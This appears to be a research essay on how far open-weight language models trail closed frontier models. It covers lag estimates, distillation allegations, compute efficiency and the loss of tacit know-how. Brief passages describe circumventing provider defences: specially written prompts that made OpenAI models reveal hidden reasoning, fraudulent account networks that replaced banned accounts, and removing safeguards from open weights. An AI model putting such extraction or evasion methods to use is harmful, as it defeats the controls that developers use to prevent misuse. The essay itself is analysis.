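Single cases depend on which models and tests one picks, so several groups calculate a general figure. Epoch AI does it day by day. Let o(t) be the score of the best open-weight model available on day t, and let F(s) be the score of the best model of any kind available on an earlier day s. Then

lag(t) = t − s*, where s* is the latest day on which F(s*) was no higher than o(t).

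The lag is the number of days since the last day when today's best open model would have been at the frontier.

Moonshot's earlier Kimi K2.6 came out on 20 April 2026 and scored 151.6 on Epoch AI's index. Google's closed Gemini 3 Pro had scored higher, at 153.5, and had been out since 18 November 2025. K2.6 was therefore at least 153 days behind when it was released, because it would not have led on any day since Gemini 3 Pro came out. The lag then grows by a day each day until a better open model reduces it.

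Because the scores are uncertain, Epoch AI uses a lenient rule for deciding when an open model has caught up with a closed one. It recalculates the index many times from random resamples of the test results, and counts the open model as caught up if it scores higher in at least 5 percent of the recalculations. Under this rule, the average lag from January to late May 2026 was four months. If the open model's best estimate has to be higher than the closed model's, the average lag is six months.

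The gap in points also favours the longer figure. Open models trailed by 8 points on average over the same period, while the frontier has been rising by 14 points a year, according to another Epoch AI analysis. At that rate, gaining 8 points takes about seven months, so four months is at the low end of what Epoch AI's data support.

The lenient rule also helps to reconcile Epoch AI's earlier average with the history of GPT-4. The GPT-4 of March 2023 scored 126 points. Mixtral-8x22B, the open model that Microsoft turned into WizardLM-2, scored 121 thirteen months later, in April 2024. The uncertainty ranges overlap, so the rule may well count Mixtral as matching GPT-4, although its best estimate was lower.

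### Estimates for 2025 and 2026

AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* compares models on 70 short hacking tasks and in simulated networks. It pairs each open model with a closed one that performed about as well, and counts the months between their releases. CAISI (2026) makes a similar comparison for GLM-5.2, which Z.ai released in June 2026, on hacking and overall capability. Mozilla uses data from the research group METR on the length of tasks that a model completes with a 50% success rate, measured by how long they take a skilled human. Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026) measures the lag in days from when the frontier first reached a given score. Two further figures come from short summaries, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* and Digital Watch's *DeepSeek V4 trails US frontier by eight months, according to CAISI evaluation*.

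| Estimate | Models and period | Capability | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | Average, January 2023 to October 2025 | General | 3 months |
| Epoch AI | Average, January to May 2026 | General | 4 months (6 on the stricter rule) |
| CAISI | GLM-5.2, June 2026 | General | 6 months |
| Digital Watch, on CAISI's test | DeepSeek V4 Pro, April 2026 | General | About 8 months |
| Mozilla | September 2026 report | Length of task | 4.4 months |
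| Raschka | Kimi K3.1 Pro, on 3 December 2026 | General | 93 days |
| AISI | Open models from January to September 2025 | Hacking | 6 to 10 months |
| AISI | GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, 2026 | Hacking | 4 to 7 months |
| CAISI | GLM-5.2, June 2026 | Hacking | 4 months |
| Epoch AI | GLM-5.3, October 2026 | Hacking | 6 to 7 months |

By most of these estimates, open-weight models would reach the leader's starting point during or shortly after the six-month safety pause in Bostrom's example.

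AISI's range of four to seven months comes from GLM-5.2's results on two kinds of test. On the short tasks, GLM-5.2 did about as well as the best closed models from four months earlier. In the simulated company network, it got as far as a closed model almost seven months older. DeepSeek V4-Pro did worse in the network, finishing below a seven-month-old closed model that had not been at the frontier. AISI regards the network results as weaker evidence because it has few such networks. But these longer tests are closer to a real intrusion, which takes a long sequence of steps.

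It is harder to tell whether the lag is shrinking. AISI's hacking figure fell from 2025 to 2026, while Epoch AI's general figure rose slightly. In Mozilla's fit, the task length of open models doubles every 3.9 months and that of closed models every 5.5, which would close the gap in under a year if the trends continued. Dborin (2026), in *A Frontier Open Source LLM Will Be Released On 3rd December 2026*, shows that such extrapolations may be unreliable. He extended the trend in a widely used index from the company Artificial Analysis and found that the lag would reach zero on 3 December 2026. When he repeated the exercise on 18 separate benchmarks (standard tests for comparing models), he found that the average lag had stayed almost flat at just under five months and that a large part of the models' total improvement had come in coding.

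On 3 December, Raschka's count for Kimi K3.1 Pro was 93 days. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat* gives K3.1 Pro 47 points on the Artificial Analysis index, against 65 for Anthropic's Fable 5.2. It estimates that Chinese models could fall as much as nine months behind because of tighter American controls on chips and closed developers' defences against distillation. The nine-month figure is a forecast, and Artificial Analysis had recently changed its method, which pushed the Chinese models down slightly. Still, because the lag depends on hardware and access, it can grow as well as shrink.

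### What the estimates leave out

The estimates in the table cover only models that outsiders can test. Epoch AI notes that leading closed laboratories do not always release their most capable models, for safety, commercial or competitive reasons, and that this probably makes the true gap larger than its estimate. Unreleased models matter most to the open-early, close-later plan, since a developer that judged a model too dangerous might not offer it even as a service. Outsiders could then neither know its scores nor learn from its answers, so it might stay unmatched for longer than the published lags, which apply to models whose developers withhold the weights but sell access.

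Another problem is that developers release models some time after finishing them. OpenAI finished training GPT-4 in August 2022 and released it in March 2023, so it had the model for about 23 months before Llama-3-405B matched it, rather than 16. It announced o3 on 20 December 2024 and released it 117 days later, on 16 April 2025, a delay as long as many estimates of the whole lag. Followers also delay release. K3 was finished at least eleven days before its weights came out, and Z.ai was still holding GLM-5.3's weights when it announced the model. The delays on both sides partly cancel out when estimating how long followers take to build an equivalent, but the leader's delay has to be added to the lag to estimate how long it had the capability to itself.

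Benchmark scores can also make followers look closer to the leading models than they are. Epoch AI reports evidence that open-weight models do worse than closed models on private tests, plausibly because their developers tune them more for the public ones. CAISI's evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro is consistent with this, as it put the model about eight months behind overall when Epoch AI's average lag was four months. The two organisations also use different tests and formulas, so tuning may not explain the whole difference.

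Some errors may instead make the lag overstate how much protection withholding the weights gives. AISI did not try to get the best possible performance out of the open models, and says it probably underestimated them slightly. In the joint test of K3, the evaluators switched off the closed models' safeguards to measure the models' maximum capabilities. An ordinary criminal would face the closed models with their safeguards on, but could remove K3's altogether, so a weaker open model may be more useful to them than a frontier closed one.

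yaroslavvb (2026), in *How far behind is open-source AI?*, separates two quantities that the word "behind" tends to merge. In June 2026 GLM-5.2 scored 51 on the Artificial Analysis index and matched a closed model released 3.4 months earlier. At the same date the best closed model, Fable 5, was at 60. The 3.4 months bears on a danger with a fixed threshold, and the nine points bear on a race between developers. A short lag can go with a wide gap when closed models have just made a large jump, as AISI says they did in hacking in April 2026.

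Scores for older models are another source of error, particularly for claims about the long-run trend. The Artificial Analysis index uses today's hard tests for every model, so models from 2023 all score low, and yaroslavvb warns that their ranking is noisy.

### Downloadable is not the same as usable

Anyone with enough disk space can copy K3. The download is 1.56 terabytes (Willison, *moonshotai/Kimi-K3*, 2026), which is between six and seven times the size of all four LLaMA models together but fits on one external drive. Running K3 takes much more hardware, because a model's weights normally have to be in fast memory while it works. According to Spheron's *Deploy Kimi K3 on GPU Cloud* (2026), Moonshot recommends a system with 64 or more accelerators (specialised AI chips). NVIDIA lists 32 of its H200 chips, or 16 of a newer type, for its own setup. A user's report, *Kimi-K3 on 16× H200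 141GB*, describes a working installation on 16 H200s in two machines, where the weights fill about 103 gigabytes of each chip's memory.

Quantisation made LLaMA small enough for personal computers, but it can shrink K3 much less because K3's published file already uses only about four and a half bits per weight.

Companies can rent such machines, and governments can afford them. An individual can pay a hosting company to run the model, but that company then controls the service and could monitor or refuse the user, as with a closed model. Running a comparable model at home means waiting for a smaller one. Epoch AI estimated in August 2025 that models small enough for consumer graphics chips match the frontier within a year. Someone who needs the privacy of a home computer is therefore further behind than the headline lag of four months suggests.

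Good hardware is not enough either. In a 2026 developer survey by Mozilla and SlashData, open models were used in live products 12 percentage points less often than closed ones. Mozilla blames a lack of convenient tools rather than the models' ability. The rate of use in live products rose with company size for closed models but stayed flat for open ones, which suggests that money alone does not solve the problem.

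Commey puts this into a formula. Let L be, as before, the time needed to obtain what a developer withholds, now for a single actor and with theft or a competitor's model among the possible routes. Let d be the delay between a public release and the moment the actor has the model working. After a release the actor can use the capability from

min(L, d),

whichever comes first. Both quantities differ from one actor to the next. For a well-equipped laboratory d may be a few days, but for a volunteer who maintains a piece of free software it may be many months.

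In his baseline, Commey assumes that sophisticated attackers would need about 1.05 years on average to find a substitute for a withheld model, and ordinary defenders about 1.43 years. Under his probability model, 61 percent of these attackers but only half of the defenders would have a substitute after one year. He chose these numbers for illustration and did not measure them. The published lags do not give the actual values either, because they are based on when a file becomes available to everyone, and a capable attacker may have a substitute before then.

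## Do followers rebuild from old public knowledge or from new disclosures?

The lags above show how soon followers catch up with a closed model, but the objection to closing late holds only if they catch up using what was already public when the developer closed. In recent cases, followers seem to have relied mostly on newer material, although nobody has measured how much each source contributes.

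### The routes to a comparable model

| Source | What keeps it supplied |
|---|---|
| Older papers and code | Nothing has to; they stay available |
| Newly published methods | Some developer has to go on publishing |
| Released weights used as a base | Old files stay available, but a better base needs a new release |
| Distillation | A closed developer has to offer its model as a service |
| Independent discovery | Followers need skilled researchers and computing power |
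| Hired staff | People have to change employers |

Commey treats such sources as separate routes, any of which may get an actor to an adequate substitute for a withheld model. Each route j has a rate λⱼ, the chance per unit of time that it succeeds. The actor uses whichever route succeeds first, so the rates add up:

λ = λ₁ + λ₂ + … + λₙ

The average wait is 1/λ, where λ is the yearly rate. Commey's baseline rate for sophisticated attackers is 0.95 a year, which gives an average wait of 1.05 years. Suppose distillation supplies 0.40 of that 0.95 (an invented figure). If the developer stopped distillation completely, the rate would fall to 0.55 and the average wait would rise to about 1.8 years, because attackers could still use the other routes.

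The sum is valid only if the routes are independent and each is sufficient alone, as Commey assumes. But building a near-frontier model looks more like a case where an actor needs several things at once and has to wait for the slowest. A company that distils a rival's model needs a capable model of its own to train on the answers, and good training methods to make use of them. Blocking one source could then hold up the others too, so the gain from blocking it would be larger than the sum implies.

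### Composer 2: a released model as a base

Cursor, which makes an AI coding program, launched a coding model called Composer 2 in March 2026. According to eWeek's *Cursor AI Admits Composer 2 Was Built on Moonshot’s Kimi Tech* (2026), users spotted references to Kimi and pressed Cursor to explain them. Cursor confirmed that it had started from Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model Moonshot had released earlier that year.

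Cursor describes the work in its *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026). The company compared several base models, partly by how well they predicted its own code, and chose K2.5, which has about a trillion weights. It then continued K2.5's pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict text, using mostly code. Finally, it trained the model with reinforcement learning on programming tasks, in an environment that closely imitated Cursor's own product.

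The extra training raised scores much more on some tests than on others. On CursorBench, which Cursor built from its engineers' own work, K2.5 scored 36.0 percent and Composer 2 scored 61.3. Two leading closed models, Anthropic's Opus 4.6 and OpenAI's GPT-5.4, scored 58.2 and 63.9. On Terminal-Bench, a public test of work at a computer's command line, Cursor measured a rise from 47.3 to 61.7. On SWE-bench Multilingual, which consists of repairs to real software, Composer 2 scored 73.7. Moonshot had reported 73.0 for K2.5, though Cursor measured it at 65.1 with its own software around the model. The largest gain was on CursorBench, but that test was also the most favourable to Composer 2, since Cursor designed it and trained the model for the same kind of work.

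Cursor's Lee Robinson told users that about a quarter of the computation behind Composer 2 went into its base model, Moonshot's K2.5. Cursor therefore used roughly three times as much computation building on K2.5 as Moonshot had used to make it. For the later Composer 2.5, built on the same base, Cursor puts its own share at 85 percent. These figures understate how much the released weights contributed, because Cursor also inherited Moonshot's choices of design and training data without having to work them out.

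The quality of the base model still mattered. Cursor tested this on a smaller open-weight model from Alibaba's Qwen family. It gave three copies different amounts of extra pretraining, then the same run of reinforcement learning. The copies that predicted code better after pretraining also scored higher after reinforcement learning. Rush draws the same conclusion for Cursor in *A technical report on Composer 2*. A company starting from a three-year-old model would probably have to make up the difference by paying for more pretraining itself.

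Composer 2 is good evidence that a follower can get close to the frontier in one field from released weights, but those weights were only a few months old. If Moonshot had stopped publishing in 2025, Cursor could have turned to another open developer. Z.ai's open-weight GLM-5 scored 42.7 on CursorBench without any extra training from Cursor, beating K2.5. Cursor depended on several companies still releasing strong models, and no single developer could have left it without a base by closing.

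Supply is more concentrated among smaller models. Thorbecke reports in *Why China can’t quit ‘open’ AI* that Alibaba's Qwen models account for more than half of the world's downloads of open models and are the base that researchers most often adapt. She wrote this in April 2026, when Alibaba had just released its third closed model.

Cursor is moving away from building on weights released by other developers. It is training a much larger model from scratch with SpaceXAI, Elon Musk's AI company, using ten times as much total computation. A released base model seems to have been most useful to Cursor while its budget was limited.

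### Published methods and independent discovery

Cursor's report also shows how much of a current training recipe comes from other groups' papers and free software. Some parts are old, such as Adam, a 2014 method for adjusting weights. Others appeared after OpenAI had stopped describing how it built its best models. For example, Cursor updated the model with a variant of GRPO, a formula that DeepSeek published in 2024 for learning from several graded attempts at the same task. Cursor dropped one term from the formula because another group had found that the term biases the model according to the length of its answers. It also used DeepEP, DeepSeek's free program for passing data between chips in models like K2.5, which use only part of their weights for each word.

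Cursor still had to run its own experiments after reading the published papers. One group had proposed ignoring attempts that ran too long, and later groups reported mixed results. Cursor tried the idea at small scale, saw no benefit and left it out. It also found that a published number format for faster training made its reinforcement learning break down, so it had to design a variant. Cursor then released much of its own low-level code but kept Composer 2's weights private. A company that keeps its models closed may therefore still add to public knowledge, and competitors can use what it releases the same week.

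DeepSeek's paper on R1 is the clearest case of a new disclosure filling a gap left by a closed developer, because OpenAI had not published its method for training o1. The paper describes R1-Zero, a version trained by reinforcement learning alone, with no worked examples of reasoning to imitate. During training, the model's score on a 2024 American mathematics competition rose from 15.6 to 71.0 percent. Any group with a strong base model could then try the same procedure.

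R1-Zero is also evidence of independent discovery, since DeepSeek found a working method without OpenAI's recipe. Moonshot published Kimi k1.5, another reasoning model trained by reinforcement learning, in the same week as R1. Two similar results so close together make it less likely that keeping o1's recipe secret for longer would have preserved much of OpenAI's lead.

The discovery was only partly independent, though. OpenAI had announced that the approach worked, which saved followers from spending money on ideas that did not. Both companies also started from language models trained on text from the web, which by then included many answers written by OpenAI's models. Their work shows that followers can work out a missing method once they know it exists. It is much weaker evidence that they could work out a method that a developer never mentions.

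Staff who change employers also carry knowledge in both directions, including knowledge of unpublished failures. No one can tell from a finished model whether its developers learned something this way or discovered it independently.

### Distillation and the allegations of 2026

Distillation, in which a student model learns from a teacher model, gives followers access to a capability even when its method and weights are secret. Developers routinely distil their own models into smaller, cheaper versions. They can train the student on the teacher's internal activity or on the probability it gives to every possible next word, both of which contain more information than the finished text. An outsider using a paid service usually sees only the text. *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), a paper by the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, distinguishes authorised distillation from covert access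 by outsiders.

The Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2026) defines adversarial distillation more narrowly, as unauthorised extraction at scale for the benefit of a foreign adversary. An American start-up that broke the same terms of service would fall outside this definition. CNAS also points out that open developers distil legitimately, as the Allen Institute for AI did for Olmo 3.

Distillation can transfer much of a model's ability with relatively little data. In the R1 paper, DeepSeek reported training smaller open-weight models on about 800,000 examples that R1 had produced. One of them, based on a Qwen model with 32 billion weights, scored 72.6 percent on the mathematics competition, against R1's 79.8. But DeepSeek had full access to its own model's reasoning, which makes distillation easier than it is for an outsider.

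In February 2026 Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, another Chinese developer, of extracting capabilities from its Claude models. Anthropic counted more than 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Anthropic does not sell access to Claude in China, and it said the companies had used resellers who ran networks of accounts and replaced any that it banned.

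The three alleged campaigns involved over 13 million exchanges by MiniMax, over 3.4 million by Moonshot and over 150,000 by DeepSeek, which is less than one percent of the total. According to Anthropic, MiniMax and Moonshot mainly targeted coding and the use of software tools. DeepSeek had Claude grade answers against set criteria, so that the grades could serve as rewards in reinforcement learning. It also asked Claude to write out the reasoning that might lie behind a finished answer, which produces training material that a closed developer would normally hide. Even a small number of such exchanges might be valuable.

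Anthropic said it was highly confident about who was behind the campaigns, based on internet addresses, payment and request records, and in some cases confirmation from other companies. It traced some of DeepSeek's accounts to individual researchers. It published summaries of this evidence but not the records, so outsiders cannot check the attribution. None of the three companies had responded publicly when TechInformed covered the accusations.

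Anthropic detected MiniMax's campaign while it was still going on, and released a new Claude model during it. Anthropic says MiniMax redirected nearly half of its traffic to the new model within 24 hours. If that is right, MiniMax placed most value on the latest capabilities, which no earlier publication could have contained.

Just Security quotes OpenAI as telling a committee of the US House of Representatives that DeepSeek employees had written code to collect American models' outputs for distillation and had found ways around OpenAI's access restrictions. SecureWorld's *U.S. Agencies Call Out China's Industrial-Scale Distillation of Frontier AI Models* (2026) reports that on 8 September three US agencies, including the FBI, issued an advisory naming six Chinese companies. The agencies called distillation the "critical core" of the companies' strategy for developing models.

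Later that month, Anthropic alleged that Moonshot had secretly sent almost 300,000 of its own customers' requests to Claude and presented the answers as Kimi's, according to NDTV Profit's *Moonshot Secretly Routed User Requests Through Claude, Anthropic Says*. Anthropic believes Moonshot then trained on the answers. The routing alone would not prove that, because a company might do it only to give customers better answers. Moonshot declined to comment. DeepSeek and Xiaomi, which Anthropic accused of similar practices, did not respond.

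China's Commerce Ministry answered on the companies' behalf in a statement that CSET translated as *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter’s Question about the United States*. The ministry said that the American claims lacked evidence and that many American companies had distilled Chinese models. It also argued that Chinese models follow American ones too quickly for distillation to explain them. This argument is stronger for a whole model than for its last stage of training, which a company can redo in weeks.

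### How much did distillation contribute to Kimi K3?

The dispute over Kimi K3 is the best available case for judging how much distillation contributes, because the dates are known. Moonshot launched K3 on 16 July 2026. According to The Insider, a Russian news site, White House science adviser Michael Kratsios then said that Moonshot had distilled Anthropic's Fable model on a large scale, acquired restricted Nvidia chips and used others in Thailand. Ryan Greenblatt of the research group Redwood Research found that K3 identified itself as Claude in a significant share of its answers.

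A model calling itself Claude is weak evidence that its developer deliberately copied Claude. The model may have picked up the name from text written by Claude, which is common on the web, or from training data that someone else produced with Claude. The name also doesn't show how much capability the model gained from that text.

The dates also limit what Fable can have contributed. Customers could use Fable 5 for a few days in June before Anthropic disabled it, and then again from 1 July, about two weeks before K3's launch. Moonshot must have finished most of K3's training by then, since pretraining such a large model takes a long time. Fable's answers could have improved at most the final stage, although Moonshot could have collected answers from older Claude models over a much longer period. Anthropic has since said in *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) that one distillation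 case involved a model of the Fable or Mythos class, but its summary doesn't name the company.

OpenAI's accusation has a similar problem of timing. Ruberry (2026), in *OpenAI accuses top Chinese lab of distilling models*, reported on 30 September that OpenAI was also accusing Moonshot of wide-scale distillation. Business Today's *ChatGPT copied to train Kimi AI?* reports that, starting on 1 July, somebody used specially written prompts to make OpenAI's models reveal their hidden reasoning. OpenAI saw up to 16,000 such requests from more than 4,000 users on 24 and 25 July, and had shut the campaign down by 28 July. It was unsure whether everyone involved belonged to one group, but believed that people associated with Moonshot were at the core of the campaign. The peak came eight days after K3's launch, so the answers collected then could have helped Moonshot's later models but not the K3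 that evaluators had already tested.

*AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3* (Shen, 2026) reports that within a week of K3's launch, outside researchers objected to the lack of evidence for these claims, and some pointed to the model's technical innovations. They objected before Anthropic and OpenAI published details in September. Those details strengthen the claim that Moonshot collected outputs, but they don't show what it gained from them.

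Measuring how much the outputs helped would require training the same model with and without them, and only the accused companies could do that. In February, Anthropic claimed that Chinese developers' advances depend "in significant part" on extracted capabilities. In July, it said more specifically that distillation cannot bring China level with the United States but can bring it within a few months of it. Anthropic competes with these companies and has used distillation as an argument in its campaign for tighter export controls on chips. Its estimate may be correct, but it comes from an interested party that published no calculation.

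A closed developer that wants to limit distillation can check its customers more carefully, hide its model's reasoning or, at the extreme, not offer the model at all.

### How fast the public stock ages

An old method still works, but better methods come to reach the same level with less computation. In *Algorithmic progress in language models*, Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024) used more than 200 results from 2012 to 2023 on two standard tests of predicting text to estimate how much computation different generations of models needed to reach the same score. The requirement halved about every eight months, which means algorithmic efficiency grew almost threefold a year. The 95 percent confidence interval for the halving time is five to fourteen months, or growth of roughly 5.3-fold down to 1.8-fold a year.

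Epoch AI estimated in December 2025 that the gain was about sixfold a year, again with a wide range. A developer using three-year-old methods would need 27 times as much computation as one using current methods if efficiency grows threefold a year, and 216 times as much if it grows sixfold.

Karpathy's reproductions of GPT-2 suggest a slower rate for small models. Their cost fell about 2.6-fold a year, and part of that drop came from cheaper computing. But he was one programmer working on a single model, so he may not have used every available improvement.

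These estimates rely largely on models whose developers published their results, so they measure how fast methods improved in public. Closed developers may have improved faster or slower.

In *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023) describe two ways that rising efficiency affects the gap between rich and poor developers. The access effect is that more people can afford to reach any given level of capability, and the performance effect is that everybody gets more out of the same budget. If efficiency triples, a university that could afford one unit of computation can do what used to take three, which may bring it past some dangerous threshold. A company with 100 units can do what used to take 300. The company is still likely to discover new capabilities first, and Pilz and colleagues suggest that it could use the interval to prepare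 defences before those capabilities spread.

The argument assumes that both sides get the improvement. If a developer keeps a better method to itself, only that developer gets the performance effect, and outsiders' costs fall only as chips become cheaper and as outsiders find or obtain improvements of their own.

### An illustrative calculation

Suppose that insiders stop disclosing anything on a certain date and that outsiders start with the same methods and the same amount of computation, C. Both sides increase their computation s-fold a year. Insiders also improve their efficiency g-fold a year, while outsiders keep only the public stock of the closing date. After t years, insiders can do what would have taken C × (s × g)^t at the closing date. Outsiders have C × s^t, and they need a further x years to draw level with what insiders had at t:

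s^(t + x) = (s × g)^t

x = t × ln g / ln s

With s = 5, close to the growth that Epoch AI has found in the computation used to train leading language models, and t = 1, x is about 8 months if g = 3 and about 13 months if g = 6. Outsiders therefore reach every level eventually by using more computation with old methods, but each new level takes them longer to match, so in a race the insiders' lead grows every year. If a danger begins at a fixed level of capability that insiders reach one year after closing, freezing public knowledge delays outsiders from reaching it by several months to about a year.

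The estimates in the previous section mostly start from the open model and count back to the date when its score would have led. For an observer u years after closing, that lag is

u × ln g / (ln s + ln g).

| Insiders' gain in efficiency | Wait to match a closed model finished in year 1 | Lag observed after 1 year | After 2 years | After 3 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3-fold a year | 8 months | 5 months | 10 months | 15 months |
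| 6-fold a year | 13 months | 6 months | 13 months | 19 months |

The measured lags are shorter than the calculation predicts. OpenAI stopped describing its best models in any detail with GPT-4, in March 2023, so the last column is the closest match for the first half of 2026. Most estimates of the lag in general capability for that period are between four and eight months, about half the predicted lag or less. The calculation also implies that the lag should have grown by five or six months every year, but Epoch AI's average rose only from three months to four.

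The gap suggests that outsiders' methods kept improving. If they improve h-fold a year, the lag becomes u × ln(g/h) / ln(s × g). A six-month lag after three years requires h to be about 1.9 when g is 3 and about 3.4 when g is 6. Outsiders would then have gained much of the insiders' progress from sources other than the public knowledge of 2023. Those sources could include distillation, followers' own research and papers such as DeepSeek's.

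The formula does not show which source a follower used, because h is the same whether the follower reads about a method, extracts its results from a paid service or invents it. The gap between the predicted and estimated lags may also be smaller than it looks. The predicted lag after three years is about ten months if efficiency grows 1.8-fold a year, the low end of Ho and colleagues' range. That is not far from the US government's eight-month estimate for DeepSeek V4 Pro. Published lags probably also understate how far behind followers are, as the previous section explained.

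The calculation probably understates how much outsiders gained from elsewhere, because it assumes they began with as much computation as the leaders. They probably began with less, and with s = 5, a budget five times smaller adds a full year to the wait for any closed model.

GPT-4's release is also an imperfect closing date, because only OpenAI's practice changed then. Meta, DeepSeek, Alibaba and others published methods and weights throughout the period. A test of how far outsiders could get with only the old public knowledge would require the leading developers to all stop publishing at about the same time, which they have never done.

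## Does know-how stay with trained people, or can it be lost?

Know-how can be lost even when papers and files survive, because people forget. Followers catch up partly through staff who change employers and bring their tacit knowledge with them. If building a frontier model depends on such knowledge, some of what developers have made public could lose its value without being deleted, because nobody would know how to use it. This is the best hope for anyone who wants to reverse openness, but the evidence supports it only modestly. Know-how fades when people stop practising, and a developer that stops sharing its work usually keeps building models, as do its rivals.

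### What papers leave out

Papers on language models usually report the amount of training text but little about how the developer chose it. DeepSeek reported that it trained V3, the model underneath R1, on 14.8 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words). A team assembling such a collection has to decide which web pages to discard, how to recognise near-duplicates and how much code to include. It learns which of these decisions matter by training models on different mixtures.

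Failed experiments also mostly go unpublished. Cursor's report on Composer 2 mentioned a training idea that hadn't helped, but researchers rarely get much credit for such results. Someone who worked on those experiments can steer a new employer away from ideas that would waste weeks of computing time.

Experience also matters while a large training job is running. The job can use thousands of chips for weeks, some chips break, and the model's error sometimes shoots up for no obvious reason. Someone has to decide whether to wait, go back to a saved copy or change a setting. Meta reported in 2022 that hardware failures led to at least 35 manual restarts in about two months while it trained OPT-175B, a language model with 175 billion weights, on 992 chips. When the training became unstable, the team returned to an earlier saved copy and made the model learn in smaller steps. Meta also published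 the team's logbook, so some of this experience reached outsiders.

Meta later trained Llama-3-405B on about 16,000 chips. Over one 54-day period the job stopped 466 times, but Meta's engineers had to intervene significantly only three times because software handled the rest. The two counts are not strictly comparable, but they suggest that Meta had turned much of its staff's skill into programs, which will still work after the engineers who wrote them have left.

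### Where the people went

In 2017 eight researchers working at Google published the Transformer, the neural-network design behind nearly all current language models. By 2023 all eight had left. Aidan Gomez co-founded Cohere, Noam Shazeer co-founded Character.AI, Llion Jones co-founded Sakana AI, and Łukasz Kaiser joined OpenAI. The design was already public, so their new companies gained experience in making it work rather than a major secret. Google could still train Transformers because it had kept its code and the eight researchers' colleagues. But it still valued the people who had left, and in 2024 it paid a reported $2.7 billion in a deal that licensed Character.AI's technology and brought Shazeer back.

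Guillaume Lample and Timothée Lacroix, who co-wrote Meta's LLaMA paper, left Meta in 2023 and founded Mistral AI with Arthur Mensch of DeepMind. Mistral released its first open-weight model that September, seven months after LLaMA. If Meta had kept LLaMA secret, Lample and Lacroix would still have known how to train such a model. But Mistral also had ample funding and many published methods to draw on, so its success does not show how much Lample and Lacroix's experience contributed.

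DeepSeek is a better test of whether a follower needs such recruits. In *A Deep Peek into DeepSeek AI's Talent and Implications for US Innovation*, Zegart and Johnston (2025) set out to trace the careers of all 223 contributors to DeepSeek's five main papers, which appeared between January 2024 and early 2025. They looked up each name in OpenAlex, a public catalogue of research that records authors' institutions, and found profiles for 211 and institutions for 201.

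Of those 201, 111 (55 percent) had only ever belonged to Chinese institutions. Another 49 had belonged to an American institution at some point, 31 of them for only one year. In 2025, only 15 of the 201 had an American affiliation. Google is the only leading AI developer among the 65 American institutions in the study, and only one of the researchers had been affiliated with it. If training a frontier model required an apprenticeship at a leading American laboratory, DeepSeek should have had more former employees of such laboratories.

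The data probably contain mistakes, possibly because OpenAlex merged the records of different people with the same name. The list of American institutions includes Pfizer, Amgen, a children's hospital and a cancer centre, and Zegart and Johnston link Dejian Yang, one of 31 people who contributed to all five papers, to the British branch of Pharmaron, a drug-research company. Such errors would mostly add foreign jobs that DeepSeek's researchers never had, so the true share who never left China may be higher than 55 percent. They would also inflate the citation counts that led Zegart and Johnston to conclude that the team was more experienced than the press had thought.

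A researcher who has worked only in China could still have been trained by an American company. An opinion article in The Stanford Review points out that many Chinese researchers trained at Microsoft's research lab in China. A catalogue may well list such a lab as Chinese.

The Hoover Institution, where Zegart works, published an update in June 2026 that added two later DeepSeek papers and raised the number of researchers to 356. The result barely changed. Of the 271 researchers with known affiliations, 145 (53.5 percent) had spent their whole recorded careers at Chinese institutions.

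Judging by the company's papers, DeepSeek's staff learned by training larger and larger models. Its largest model had 67 billion weights in January 2024, 236 billion in May and 671 billion in December. A group that starts from published work and can pay for a similar series of training runs can apparently acquire most of the skill by itself.

### The case that a technology can be forgotten

The best-known argument that know-how can be lost concerns nuclear weapons. *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons*, by the sociologists MacKenzie and Spinardi (1995), argues that designing a bomb takes skills that exist only in people. If all designers stopped for about two generations and trained no successors, those skills might vanish. Nuclear weapons would then be "uninvented" in the limited sense that anyone who wanted a bomb would have to reinvent much of the design,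 even though the physics would still be in textbooks.

In a chapter of *Knowing Machines*, MacKenzie and Spinardi report that the physicists who started the American bomb project thought designing the weapon would be easy once they had the uranium or plutonium. Robert Oppenheimer estimated that three experienced theorists and perhaps as many younger ones could solve the theoretical problems. Less than three years later, his laboratory at Los Alamos had a technical staff of about 3,000, many of them working on engineering problems the physicists had not foreseen.

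Later nuclear weapons teams had to learn the same things themselves, even when they had the earlier team's documents. The spy Klaus Fuchs gave the Soviet Union a detailed diagram and description of the first American plutonium bomb. Soviet scientists set out to copy it but still had to repeat the calculations and experiments, and they took four years, slightly longer than the Americans had needed for the original. When the United States opened a second weapons laboratory at Livermore in 1952, its staff could read everything that Los Alamos had written. Their first two tests, in 1953, both failed, one so badly that the tower holding the bomb was left standing. This is weaker evidence than the Soviet case, because Livermore was trying a new design.

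MacKenzie and Spinardi interviewed nearly fifty current and former staff of weapons laboratories. Designers told them that a newcomer needed five years to become useful and perhaps ten to learn the job fully. One tried to write a classified textbook of weapons design but gave up because the subject was "too dynamic". By one estimate, the United States had about fifty good designers in the late 1980s.

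The American government later lost part of this know-how by accident. It had stopped making Fogbank, a classified material used in the W76 warhead, and needed more to refurbish old warheads. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, reported in March 2009 that the responsible agency had spent $69 million dealing with Fogbank production problems. The first refurbished warhead was delayed from September 2007 to September 2008. According to Fox News, the agency built a new plant in Tennessee to make the material and also tried unsuccessfully to find a substitute.

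Los Alamos scientists later traced the problems in producing Fogbank again to an impurity in an original ingredient. The new process removed this impurity. The people who made the first batches had not known that Fogbank depended on it, so better records would not have helped.

The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, a research group that favours arms control, sees evidence of terrible management in the audit but none of missing expertise. The audit does blame management, because the agency failed to carry out its plan for handling the risk. But the agency needed that plan only because Fogbank had become difficult to make. The government eventually succeeded in making it, about a year late and at a cost that was small for a weapons programme.

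### Replies to the uninvention argument

MacKenzie and Spinardi concede that later teams know roughly how hard the task is, which the first team did not, and can bring skills from civilian nuclear power and other military work. They also concede that a crude bomb may need much less skill than the refined weapons American designers worked on. In a newspaper article, *Isn't it time we forgot about the atomic bomb?*, they add that nothing in their research rules out someone building a crude device fairly quickly by taking short cuts.

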